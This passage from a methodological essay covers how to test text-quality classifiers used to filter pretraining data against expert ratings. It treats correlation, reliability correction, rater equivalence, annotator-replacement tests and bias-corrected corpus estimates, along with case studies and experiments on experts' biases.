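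Weighting works only if every page had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Hand-picked pages, such as a fluent hoax or a plumber's blunt but accurate advice, can expose particular faults, but they have no sampling probability, so the designer should report results on them separately.

### Which statistic answers which question

| Statistic | Question |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Do the classifier and the experts put pages in a similar order? |
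| AUROC (also written ROC-AUC) | How often does the classifier rank a random good page above a random bad one? |
| Precision at the cutoff | How much of what the filter keeps is good? |
| Recall at the cutoff | How much of the good text does the filter keep? |
| Confidence interval | How different might the result be with another sample of pages? |

A rank correlation compares positions instead of scores, so it doesn't matter that the classifier uses a scale from 0 to 1 and the annotators use one from 0 to 6. The correlation can be high just because both put the worst pages at the bottom, even if the classifier orders the rest almost at random. Recalculating it for only the pages near the cutoff will show whether this has happened.

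AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing classifiers but a poor guide to what a filter will keep. If the classifier in the base-rate example gives only yes-or-no answers, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.85 on both the balanced test and the corpus. But its precision is 89% on the balanced test and 14% on the corpus.

Precision and recall describe the filter itself, but they require the designer to decide which expert ratings count as good. She should decide before she sees the classifier's results, or she may pick the definition that makes it look better. The filter will also score pages to which the virtue doesn't apply, and may keep some of them. The designer can report the ones it keeps as a third group, alongside the good and bad pages that pass.

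For a correlation of 0.45 in a simple random sample of 500 pages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.52. With 100 pages, it runs from about 0.28 to 0.59. Unequal weights usually widen the interval. A practical way to calculate it is the bootstrap. A program redraws the rated pages with replacement within each score group, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this a few thousand times. If many pages come from the same few websites, the program should redraw whole sites, because pages from one site tend to have the same faults. The same redraws can show whether the virtue classifier reliably beats a simple word counter.

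### Allowing for unreliable ratings

Disagreement among the annotators accounts for part of the gap between a correlation of 0.45 and a perfect 1, and the designer can estimate how much.

Let T be the average rating that a page would get from an unlimited number of similar annotators, X the average from the three she hired, and C the classifier's score. The difference between X and T is scatter. If the scatter is unrelated to both T and C, then C has the same covariance with X as with T, because the scatter adds nothing on average. It does make X more spread out. Reliability R is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, so the standard deviation of X is that of T divided by √R. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

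corr(C, X) = √R × corr(C, T).

In the study of intelligence reports, the average of three raters' scores had a reliability of 0.608. The square root of that, about 0.78, is the highest expected correlation between any classifier and the average. If the designer observes a correlation of 0.45, the classifier's estimated correlation with T is 0.45/0.78, or about 0.58.

By the same formula, this classifier would correlate with one rater at about 0.35 and with the average rating of fifteen at about 0.55. A published correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many raters were averaged.

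The correction can easily go wrong if the scatter is related to the classifier's scores. Perhaps the three annotators like long pages more than most annotators would, and the classifier likes them too. A correlation of just 0.2 between the scatter and the classifier's scores would put the true figure at 0.42, lower than the 0.45 she observed.

The reliability must also come from the same kind of pages, raters and rating guide. If three people rating web pages had a reliability of 0.5, the corrected figure would be 0.64 instead of 0.58. Oversampling extreme scores can also raise reliability by making the pages differ more, so the designer should calculate reliability and correlation with the same weights. The formula applies to ordinary correlations and is only approximate for rank correlations. The designer should not correct for noise in the classifier's own scores, because the filter will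 use those scores, noise included.

Even a sound correction estimates agreement with T, the judgment of an unlimited panel, and that judgment could be wrong. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, explain why we can't correct for such errors without knowing how human and classifier errors overlap. Suppose human labels are right on 90 of 100 items. A perfect classifier would agree with them on 90, but so would a classifier that was right on only 80, if it copied all ten human errors and made ten different ones.

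### How many raters the classifier is worth

A correlation of 0.58 is hard to interpret for a developer deciding between using a classifier and hiring human raters. Resnick and colleagues propose a more concrete measure, rater equivalence, which is the size of the smallest human panel that would perform as well as the classifier.

To calculate a classifier's rater equivalence, they hold back one person's label for each item and try to predict it from the labels of a panel of one, two, three or more other people. Larger panels predict better, so the curve of score against panel size rises. The rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the classifier's score. They use other items to turn a panel's labels into a probability. If items with two yeses and a no got another yes 90% of the time, a panel with those labels predicts a 90% chance of yes.

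They applied this to CredBank, a collection of 1,377 news events that 30 crowd workers each rated for credibility. An earlier research team had built a classifier that used the language of related tweets to predict what share of workers would call an event "certainly accurate", then sorted events into four bands by predicted share. The team had reported precision and recall of 50–75%. Workers actually gave that label 83.1% of the time in the top band (predicted share above 90%) and 77.7% of the time in the bottom band (below 60%), compared with 79.7% across all events. Knowing an event's band therefore barely helped predict how workers had rated it.

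The classifier was equivalent to 0.48 of a rater, so someone could do as well by asking one worker about 48% of the events and assuming the average for the rest. Even a full rater's answer gave little information about the next rater's. If one worker chose "certainly accurate", the chance that the next would do so rose only from 79.7% to 81.4%, and if the first worker didn't choose it, the chance fell to 73.1%. The result is about news credibility, so we can't use it to predict how a virtue classifier would do, but it shows that when one label dominates, a classifier can have respectable-looking precision and recall and still be nearly useless.

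In the intelligence study, a single rater's reliability was 0.366, so one rater would correlate with T at about 0.60. The invented classifier has a corrected correlation of 0.58, so by this rough comparison it would do slightly worse than one rater.

Resnick and colleagues also measured votes directly, using data from a game in which people chose between two images from Reddit. They treated the image with more net upvotes as a prediction of which one a person would prefer. Most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes, yet the vote counts predicted preferences only as well as 2.39 raters would. Taste in images is very different from the quality of an argument, but the result is a warning that a large number of votes doesn't guarantee a precise measure of what another person will think.

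The figure also depends on how the human panel's labels are combined, because any classifier looks good when compared with a weak panel. When the researchers used a small panel's raw vote share as its prediction, this treated one person's choice as nearly certain, and the panel did so badly that Reddit's votes appeared to be worth 11.41 raters. Panel size is also limited. One rater per page is held back, so a gold set with three raters per page only allows comparisons with panels of one or two. The designer could have more people rate a subset of pages to allow comparisons with larger panels.

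Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the results, at least where the right answer is a matter of judgment. If 60% of people would call a page charitable, a classifier that labels it charitable agrees with 60% of them. That label would almost always match the majority vote of a large panel, but scoring against the majority would hide how divided people were. Whether a page reports its source correctly, however, is usually a matter of fact, which the designer should establish if she can.

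### Could the classifier replace an annotator?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a yes-or-no test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. A designer can apply the same test to a virtue classifier after converting its scores to the annotators' scale.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. If Gita is left out, a program checks on each page whether the model's rating or Gita's is closer to the ratings of the remaining annotators, with a tie counting for both. Let ρ_f be the share of pages on which the model is at least as close as Gita, and ρ_h the share on which Gita is at least as close as the model. The model beats Gita if the data show, at a chosen level of significance, that

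ρ_f > ρ_h − ε.

The margin ε gives the model an allowance for being cheaper than the annotators. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled non-experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The model passes if, after a correction for running several tests at once, it beats at least half the annotators. They recommend using at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

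The model can be slightly worse than Gita and still pass the comparison with Gita. Suppose the model is closer on 30 of 100 pages, Gita is closer on 40, and they tie on 30. Then ρ_f is 0.60 and ρ_h is 0.70, a difference of 0.10, which is within the expert margin of 0.2. With 100 pages, the model fails because the evidence is too weak (p is about 0.12). With 300 pages and the same shares, it would pass (p is about 0.02, before the correction for multiple tests). A model may therefore fail only because the gold set is small.

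At least one of six language models passed with some prompting method on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried. But success varied within datasets. On skin lesion images, all the models tested passed on features involving color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On text summaries, most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. This variation is another reason to test each item of the rating guide separately.

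The test requires the same annotators to rate every page, which is difficult if fact-checkers score some pages and other people divide the rest. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The program repeatedly samples pages with three human ratings each, replaces one rating per page with the model's, and recalculates agreement among the three. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha is 0.6 for the humans alone, it may fall no lower than 0.56 when the model replaces one of them.

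Eighteen language models were tested on 20 datasets and passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. The rate rose to 47% when each model used its best prompting method. No model passed on a dataset about persuasiveness. About 100 items were often enough for the test. In one dataset with independent correct answers, the test passed eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as the average human and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

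A pass means little if the humans barely agree. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model answering at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement on some charity items might be lower than that. Omar and colleagues also note that biases shared by humans and the model limit every test of this kind.

The two tests determine only whether a virtue classifier could replace a human annotator on the panel. A classifier that fails both can still be useful, because it can score a billion pages that annotators will never read.

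### When the errors follow a pattern

Developers may also use a classifier's scores to draw conclusions about a corpus, such as whether blogs support their claims better than news sites. As with the votes, systematic errors do the most harm, because they can make groups of documents appear to differ when they don't.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) gives an example with toxicity labels from large language models. The study covers 1.25 million news comments labeled by crowd workers. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" (or a related form such as "your") and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single crowd worker, the figures were 6% and 10%.

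Replies address people more often the deeper they are in a thread. With each level of replies, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 according to Haiku's. To test whether the pronoun "you" was responsible, the study changed it to "they" or "them" throughout a sample and had Haiku relabel the comments. That removed about two thirds of the distortion.

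In another of the study's examples, exactly 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6. A labeler catches 80% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the non-toxic ones at depth 0, rising by one point per level to 11% at depth 6. Since 90% of comments are non-toxic, the share of comments flagged rises by 0.9 points per level, even though the true rate of toxicity is constant. The labeler's kappa with the human labels is 0.58, which many researchers would accept.

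A model with higher agreement can still lead to a worse conclusion. When the study made models flag as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku had a higher kappa than Google's Gemma (0.31 compared with 0.26). But toxicity rose with depth under Haiku's labels and fell under both Gemma's and the crowd's. Yue and Vance calculate that even labels with a kappa of 0.9 could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

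A virtue classifier could make the same kind of mistake with links. Suppose 2% of pages are well supported in both an old web crawl and a new one, but the share of poorly supported pages with links has grown from 20% to 60%. If the classifier wrongly passes 5% of poorly supported pages without links and 15% of those with links, it will wrongly pass 7% of all poorly supported pages in the old crawl and 11% in the new one. A developer would conclude that the share of well-supported pages had risen by about four percentage points.

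The study suggests a check that the designer can use. She takes only the pages that experts rated as lacking the virtue and sees whether the classifier's pass rate varies with links, length, hedging or type of website. If it does, the classifier may show false differences between parts of the corpus.

### Correcting estimates for the whole corpus

The gold set can also be used to correct these conclusions. Suppose the developer wants to know the average evidence score of all pages in the corpus. The classifier can score every page, but its scores may be too high or too low. The experts' scores are the reference, but they cover only a few hundred pages. Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

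estimate = average classifier score in the corpus + average of (expert score − classifier score) in the gold set.

Suppose the classifier's scores, converted to the experts' scale from 0 to 6, average 3.1 in the corpus. In the gold set they average 3.0, while the experts' scores average 2.2. The classifier scores 0.8 too high on average, so the corrected estimate for the corpus is 3.1 − 0.8 = 2.3. If the designer oversampled some pages, she uses the same weights here as before.

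This simple version can be less precise than the experts' average alone if the classifier makes large errors. A refinement called PPI++ lets the data decide how much to rely on the classifier:

estimate = average expert score + λ × (average classifier score in the corpus − average classifier score in the gold set).

Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. For a simple random sample from a much larger corpus, the best λ reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between classifier and expert scores. A correlation of 0.45 reduces the variance by about 20%, so 500 rated pages are as informative as about 627 would be without the classifier. At 0.8, they are as informative as about 1,390. A mediocre classifier saves only a little rating work, but it doesn't bias the result.

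The confidence intervals can still be too narrow when a few unusual documents have a large influence on the answer. In simulations by Yue and Vance, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the right answer as little as 55% of the time, because small uniform samples rarely included the most influential comments. Threadsafe, a method developed in the study, samples those comments more often and weights them accordingly, as the designer did with pages near the cutoff. With 250 or more human labels, its intervals contained the right answer about as often as their stated confidence level implied, and 1,000 labels were enough to rule out the rise found with Haiku. All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so the corrected average evidence score of 2.3 estimates what the experts would have given, including any mistakes they all make.

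## What earlier comparisons found

Several earlier tests resemble a test of a virtue classifier, but each lacks at least one part. Some compare easily collected labels with human ratings of something other than the virtues. A project on the EA Forum scored roughly the right qualities in the right kind of community, but compared its scores with votes instead of expert ratings.

### Grading the EA Forum

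Botas describes the project, which was part of the Future of Life Foundation's Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning, in his joint post with Brooks and Gordon. He took every fourth forum post since the start of 2024 and had a language model score it from 1 to 10 on several qualities. For each quality, the model received the post, a written rubric, and relevant context from earlier posts. The rubrics covered how sound and complete the reasoning was, how well empirical evidence supported the main claims, how much the information would matter if accurate, and whether the level of detail suited readers. The model also scored features that aren't necessarily virtues, such as the author's fame, how much debate the post would provoke, and how attention-grabbing its title was.

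Botas then compared the scores with karma. When he used a simple prompt asking for a rating of "holistic epistemic quality", smarter models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series gave scores that correlated more closely with karma. Giving the same model a more careful prompt raised the correlation further. He concluded that the scores track real quality to some extent, and that a higher correlation probably indicates a better grader.

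Botas used votes to check the grader, which is the reverse of the test a virtue classifier needs. If members partly reward something other than quality, a grader can match karma better by rewarding that other thing too.

For example, suppose a post's karma depends equally on its quality Q and on its fluent style S, with some luck:

K = 0.5Q + 0.5S + luck.

Suppose quality (Q) and style (S) are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and luck has a variance of 0.5. A grader that measures quality perfectly correlates with karma at 0.5. A grader that weights quality and style equally correlates with karma at 0.71, but its correlation with quality is only 0.71 instead of 1. An increase from 0.3 to 0.5 could mean that graders are getting better at judging quality, but an increase from 0.5 to 0.7 would have to come partly from style. Botas expected better graders to match karma more closely only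 up to some point, and thought they hadn't reached it because the correlation was still rising. In this example, the correlation would keep rising well past that point.

Still, smarter models can infer more of what members reward from little more than the text. Botas found similar correlations for posts from before and after the models' knowledge cutoff, which suggests that the models had not simply memorized karma scores during training. In the comments, he added that quality scores correlated more with karma, while controversy scores correlated more with the number of comments. The model therefore distinguishes between requests to rate quality and controversy, though it could still mistake polished writing for good reasoning.

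The author's fame correlated slightly more with the quality scores than with the scores for attention-grabbing features, which Botas called "perhaps reassuring". But the same model scored both fame and quality, so the result would look the same if it gave higher quality scores to posts by people it recognized. Removing names and other identifying details before grading would help separate the two explanations.

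One commenter doubted that chatbots, or most people, are good at epistemology, and worried that the scores measured tone or complex language, which would also correlate with karma. The same commenter suggested asking the model how "well structured" or "articulate" each post is, which would be easy to do. If those scores predicted karma as well as the reasoning scores did, the correlation with karma would not be evidence that the model was judging reasoning. Another commenter noted that a news update and jobs listing had received a particularly high score for epistemic quality. A "not applicable" option might have prevented this.

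Botas agreed that the scores partly measure features that language models misclassify as quality, and he expected the scores to be worse than karma. He argued that even crude scores are useful where no votes exist, such as before publication. He also suggested using karma to improve the prompts or the models, but this would also build the voters' biases into the grader. Gordon has already used the results in a writing tool, Winnow, whose AI reviewers comment on qualities that correlated with karma. If many forum members revise their drafts with it, later posts will partly reflect the graders' criteria, and future comparisons with karma will be harder to interpret.

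### Editors' picks as training labels

*New York Times* moderators highlight reader comments they find interesting and helpful as NYT Picks. Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017), in *Using New York Times Picks to Identify Constructive Comments*, used 15,079 of these as positive examples for a classifier. Their negative examples were 15,950 comments from Yahoo News threads that annotators had judged non-constructive as a whole. They defined a constructive comment as one that contributes to the discussion and offers relevant insights, perhaps with evidence.

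The test set was 1,121 comments from a third site, the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*, so the classifier couldn't do well just by recognizing comments from the *New York Times*. Crowd workers read the articles and labeled the comments, with three judgments for each. They labeled 603 comments constructive, and agreed 87.88% of the time on a sample of 100 annotations.

Kolhatkar and Taboada report results as F1, which combines precision P and recall R in one number:

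F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The score is the average of the F1 for constructive comments and the F1 for non-constructive comments. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49 on the test. The table compares each version's score on held-out comments from the training sources with its score against the crowd workers' labels.

| What the classifier used | Held-out weak labels | Crowd workers' labels |
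|---|---|---|
| Neural network reading the text | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Words and short phrases | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Length of comment, sentences and words | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Signs of argument, text quality and named entities | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The held-out weak labels were the only labels available without a new round of rating, and choosing by them would have favored the neural network. But the version that best matched the crowd workers had the lowest held-out score of the four. Choosing a classifier by its accuracy on held-out votes has the same problem.

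The scores also call for caution because a version that used only comment length did nearly as well as the others. The test was split almost evenly between constructive and non-constructive comments, so F1 is close to the share of correct answers. By that estimate, the best version labeled only about 56 more of the 1,121 comments correctly than length alone did, and the neural network about 22 more. Constructive comments in the test averaged 100 words, and the others averaged 24.

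The *New York Times* also tends to choose longer comments as its Picks. *Classifying Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier finding that Picks averaged 127 words, compared with 82 for other comments. The Engaging News Project's *10 things we learned by analyzing 9 million comments* reports that shorter comments on the site were less likely to become Picks.

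Editors' choices seemed to help the classifier. When Kolhatkar and Taboada replaced the Picks with comments from constructive Yahoo News threads, the neural network's F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.71. They concluded that the Picks represent constructiveness better than the Yahoo comments do. But a constructive thread can contain poor comments, so the drop may come from labeling whole threads instead of individual comments.

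A small team of moderators chooses the editors' picks, considering the commenter's region as well as the text, so these picks also aren't a community signal. The site's separate readers' picks are closer to upvotes. Training one classifier on readers' picks and another on editors' picks, then testing both on the same comments, would show whose picks make better labels.

Kolhatkar and Taboada mention a 2016 classifier by Park and colleagues that tried to tell 94 Picks from 5,174 other comments, with a precision of 0.13 and a recall of 0.60. Fewer than 2% of the comments were Picks, which helps explain why this result looks far worse than an F1 of 0.84. The figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 7% of the other comments. With the same error rates and equal numbers of Picks and other comments, its precision would have been about 0.89.

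### From editors' picks to direct ratings

Kolhatkar and colleagues later collected direct ratings of constructiveness. They had crowd workers label 12,000 comments from *The Globe and Mail* and mark specific constructive and non-constructive features in each. They warn that a simple model will rely overwhelmingly on length, which would make it easy to trick, so they checked how errors varied with length. They report that their best models worked well regardless of length. They also recorded whether workers agreed with a comment's view, to test whether agreement made workers more likely to call the comment constructive. A gold set for a virtue classifier could include the same question.

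*Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) used training labels from three to ten raters per comment. If six of ten called a comment constructive, its label was 0.6, which preserves their disagreement. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) used a shared codebook for coding English and Danish texts. Under that codebook, calling someone racist without justification isn't constructive, but giving a reasoned argument for the accusation is. A text can also be both hateful and constructive, so the coders didn't have to treat harsh language as a lack of reasons.

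Constructiveness overlaps with evidence use, but its standard is lower. In the example that Kolhatkar and colleagues place at the top of their scale, a commenter accuses a Canadian politician of promising a childcare program just to win votes, and supports this by recalling a strategist who once gave another candidate similar advice. The comment counts as constructive because it offers a reason and a personal experience. Under the sample rating guide, it would get credit for offering support but should score low for relevance, because the story is about someone else.

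### Fallacy call-outs

Reddit members sometimes name the fault in an argument with a reply such as "that's a slippery slope", which gives a reason that a downvote doesn't. Sahai, Balalau and Horincar (2021), in *Breaking Down the Invisible Wall of Informal Fallacies in Online Discussions*, used such mentions of fallacies as noisy labels, which annotators then checked. They define fallacies as persuasive arguments that give insufficient or incorrect evidence for a claim, so detecting fallacies is closer to judging evidence use than detecting constructiveness is.

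*A Dataset of News Comments with Common Logical Fallacies* (2024) describes a dataset that covers eight fallacies and has 3,358 items, including 1,650 negative examples. The texts average about three sentences, much shorter than most web articles.

Checking accusations of fallacy measures the precision of a weak label directly. But Sahai and colleagues' method can't measure recall in the same way, because a fallacy that nobody mentions never enters the sample. To find fallacies the community misses, annotators would need to read a random sample of comments that nobody had challenged.

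For *A Dataset of News Comments with Common Logical Fallacies*, crowd workers used a language model to help them write comments that each contained an assigned fallacy or a neutral argument. The researchers therefore did not have to search for fallacies, and they knew each comment's intended label in advance. The dataset has 7,706 items, 3,130 of them negative. A classifier trained on it might learn how people imitate fallacies, which may differ from how they reason when they believe what they are writing.

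ChangeMyView's moderator rulings offer another kind of label. In *Before Name-calling*, Habernal and colleagues (2018) obtained the forum's complete discussions, including deleted comments, with Reddit's cooperation. They treated a ruling that a comment was rude or hostile as a sign of an ad hominem fallacy, meaning an attack on the person instead of the argument. Moderators work from a written rule, so their rulings are more like an annotator's ratings than deltas are. But a polite straw man doesn't break that rule, so a classifier trained on these rulings would miss much of what makes a comment uncharitable.

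### Outlet labels and expressions of distrust

News researchers can label sentences with little effort by giving each one the reputation of the outlet that published it. Spinde and colleagues (2021) first trained a model on a large collection of sentences labeled this way. They then trained it further and tested it on BABE, a smaller set of 3,700 news sentences that trained experts labeled for biased wording. The model reached an F1 of 0.80, but because it learned from both kinds of labels, the score doesn't measure how well outlet labels work alone. A designer could similarly train a classifier on community votes first and then on part of the expert ratings, provided she tests it on the rest.

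In *Measuring epistemic trust*, Jones (2023) studied how people on Reddit express distrust in what others tell them. Epistemic trust here means the likelihood that someone will accept a claim because they believe the speaker is competent and sincere. Classifiers trained with weak labels detected epistemic distrust with an F1 of about 0.80 to 0.85.

Jones then applied this approach to 954 political communities. Distrust was relatively rare, but more common in communities devoted to conspiracies or controversial political topics. Communities whose moderators enforced strong norms about knowledge and evidence tended to express less distrust. These differences are plausible, which is some evidence that the classifier measures what it should. But they don't show that it labels individual comments correctly, and *Measuring Epistemic Trust* (2024), the article based on the thesis, concludes that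 the measure is probably more useful in aggregate.

Distrust can be justified. Someone who doubts a council's shopper count because the counters worked in heavy rain has a good reason, and may be thinking more carefully than someone who accepts the count without question. A virtue classifier would have to judge whether the distrust is justified.

Finer distinctions can also be much harder to detect. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) divides trust and distrust of generative AI on Reddit into 13 dimensions. Nine language models given no labeled examples had average F1 scores of only 0.43 to 0.55. All nine scored at least 0.90 on one dimension, but none scored above 0.25 on three others. GPT-5 averaged 0.44, while the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 0.55. This task differs from grading forum posts, but the result is a reason not to assume that a stronger model always annotates better.

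### Frames in wartime and election posts

In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) provide a more direct comparison with experts, though without weak labels. They asked whether a language model adapted to an online community would respond to unfamiliar events as its members do. The communities were Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram, and conservative and liberal users of X during the 2024 US presidential election.

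Experts read each community's posts about an event and grouped the community's typical responses into "epistemic frames". For Russian posts about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, one frame was to claim that the event was staged, and another was to reject the allegations by citing official bodies or a lack of formal proof. Ukrainian posts had six other frames, including an appeal to visible, verifiable facts. Two experts then labeled samples of posts, and their reported agreement (kappa) ranged from roughly 0.73 to 0.84.

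The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, the definitions of the frames and asked it to choose the main one in each post. Its F1 was 0.83 to 0.86 on human-checked posts by the military bloggers. To test it on text by other language models, they had two experts label 600 model-written responses. Its F1 on these averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.82 to 0.85 across the six combinations of community and event.

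The task was easier than judging a virtue in several ways. The researchers wrote separate frames for each event and, for many frames, listed expressions that signalled them. For the Russian posts on Bucha, these expressions included "fake" and "staged performance", and the model had only three options. About two thirds of those posts used the same frame. Scores for rare frames are unreliable. For one frame in posts about the bombing of a theater in Mariupol, the two experts' kappa was zero because they had disagreed about a single case. GPT-4, which the researchers also tested as an annotator, had an F1 of 1.00 on that frame.

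More importantly, the labels describe how people argue, not how well. A post that appeals to satellite images belongs in the frame for verifiable facts even if it misdescribes the images. A virtue classifier also needs a judgment of whether the images support the claim.

Gerard and colleagues used the labels to compare the models' responses with the communities' posts, on a scale where 0 means identical proportions of each frame and 1 means no overlap. Models trained further on a community's posts scored about 0.11 on average, compared with 0.44 for unadapted models. But prompting a model to act as a member of the community brought the average to about 0.13. Models can therefore imitate a community's habits without extra training on its posts, so these results provide little evidence of what filtering a pretraining corpus would achieve.

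### Patterns across the cases

| Case | Source of cheap labels | Reference | Main result | Difference from a virtue test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Forum grades | None; a language model used rubrics | Karma | Smarter models matched karma better | Votes are the reference |
| NYT Picks | Moderators' choices | Crowd workers | F1 of 0.84, or 0.79 from length alone | Measures constructiveness |
| Fallacy call-outs | Reddit members' accusations | Annotators | Dataset of 3,358 items | Misses fallacies nobody mentions |
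| BABE | News outlet | Trained experts | F1 of 0.80 | Measures biased wording; also trained on expert labels |
| Epistemic distrust | Weak supervision | Labeled test set | F1 of about 0.80 to 0.85 | Distrust may be justified |
| Epistemic frames | None; a language model used definitions | Two experts | F1 of 0.83 on model-written text | Identifies the type of response, not its quality |

Four of the six cases have an F1 of at least 0.80, but a virtue classifier wouldn't necessarily reach that level, because the cases measured different things, used different references, and had different mixes of labels. Only Kolhatkar and Taboada's result comes with a score for length alone, which was high enough to explain most of the classifier's apparent success. Without a similar comparison, we can't tell whether a score of 0.80 is impressive or reflects an easy shortcut.

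The cases also suggest that classifiers do best when a quality is expressed in recognizable wording, as many of the epistemic frames are. Expert agreement on empathy followed a similar pattern. If this pattern holds for the virtues, a classifier will probably match experts more closely on whether a page offers evidence than on whether the evidence supports the claim.

None of the six cases compares labels based on community votes with expert ratings of evidence use, calibration or charity. The EA Forum project comes closest to having the data needed to do this. It already has karma and model scores for about a quarter of recent posts, and Brooks has offered to share them. If philosophers graded a few hundred of those posts, as Botas suggested, researchers could measure how well both karma and the model scores match expert judgment. They could also see whether the smarter models, which match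 karma better, match the philosophers better too.

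## Do experts share the community's biases?

A classifier and a panel of experts can agree because they share a bias or because both rate reasoning accurately. The correlations on the gold set look alike in either case, so the designer needs other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### How a shared bias raises agreement

Suppose the classifier's score C and an expert's rating X each consist of virtue, bias and random noise:

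C = V + B_C + E_C

X = V + B_X + E_X

V is how much of the virtue the page really has, with a variance of 1. B is a bias, such as a liking for long pages, and E is noise. Both have a variance of 0.5, and virtue, bias and noise are unrelated to one another, so each score has a total variance of 2. If ρ is the correlation between the two biases, then

corr(C, X) = (1 + 0.5ρ) / 2.

The two scores have a correlation of 0.50 if their biases are unrelated and 0.75 if their biases are identical, but each score's correlation with V is 1/√2, or 0.71, in both cases. A designer who changed panels and saw agreement rise from 0.50 to 0.75 might think the new experts were better, when they only shared the voters' biases.

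She also can't infer from a correlation of 0.75 how well either score measures virtue. If virtue had a variance of 0.5 and the shared bias a variance of 1, the two scores would still correlate at 0.75, but each would correlate with virtue at only 0.50. They would also correlate at 0.75 if they measured no virtue and the shared bias had a variance of 1.5.

Correcting for unreliable ratings doesn't help. If all the experts have the same bias, one expert's reliability is 1.5/2 = 0.75, because the formula counts the shared bias as a real difference between pages. When the classifier also has that bias, the correction raises its correlation with the expert's ratings from 0.75 to 0.87, even further above the true 0.71. When the classifier's bias is unrelated to the experts', the correction raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.58, which is still too low.

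### Experiments on expert judgment

Psychologists have tested whether a study's results affect how experts judge its methods. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers for a journal that promoted behaviorist psychology. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Critics of behaviorism said it did, and behaviorists denied it. All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods, with no author named. In one version, the results supported the behaviorists. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves so that the same data contradicted them.

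Reviewers rated the methods on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.2 among those who saw supportive results, 2.4 among those who saw contrary results, and 3.4 among those who saw no results. The average recommendation on publication, on the same scale, was 3.2 for supportive results and 1.8 for contrary ones.

The manuscript also accidentally said that eight children had been divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who saw supportive results (25%) pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw contrary results (71%). However, the groups of reviewers were small, and the difference in methods scores only just reached statistical significance.

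Mahoney's reviewers also agreed very poorly with one another. The intraclass correlation for their methods ratings was 0.03, although they had predicted 0.69. Low reliability therefore doesn't rule out shared bias, because a panel's members can lean the same way on average and still differ widely on individual pages.

EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes a larger experiment with similar results. 210 reviewers for two orthopedic journals each read one of two versions of a clinical trial, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive. Reviewers of the positive version gave the methods higher scores, found fewer errors, and were more likely to recommend publication. This bias favors positive findings in general, so it could affect even experts with no stake in the question.

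Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that advanced science students gave higher ratings to research they agreed with, especially if their beliefs were strong. Koehler then surveyed parapsychologists and skeptics about an invented study of extrasensory perception (ESP). Ersby (2013) describes the survey in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*. Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. Different versions of the study had good or bad methods and a positive or negative result. Both groups gave higher ratings when the result matched their beliefs. The tendency was somewhat stronger among skeptics, although that difference was only marginally significant. People who identify with careful reasoning are therefore not obviously safer annotators, which matters if a designer recruits from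 a forum whose members pride themselves on it.

Experts may reach these ratings by looking harder at results they dislike. *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning* (Kaplan, 2009) cites Koehler's conclusion that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly if they agree with its findings, and become skeptical if they don't. Kaplan saw something similar in interviews with ten undergraduates. They looked for design faults in a study that supported ESP, but none raised the design of two more believable studies without prompting.

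In *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, Hergovich and colleagues (2010) asked 711 psychologists to evaluate research abstracts that differed in topic (astrology or personality traits), quality of methods, and whether the hypotheses were confirmed. The weakest astrology study had 27 participants, while the best had 187 and checked that three astrologers' ratings agreed. The psychologists rated abstracts higher in quality when the results disconfirmed astrology.

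The size of these effects is uncertain. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* reports on a later experiment that found a modest preference for significant results. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out striking results afterward. Discover adds that the few earlier studies with similar designs had generally found larger effects.

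All these experiments used scientific reports, often on questions the reviewers cared about. Annotators are unlikely to care much about the cause of a damp cellar, so this bias should mostly affect pages on contested subjects, where charity also matters most.

### Annotators' attitudes and toxicity ratings

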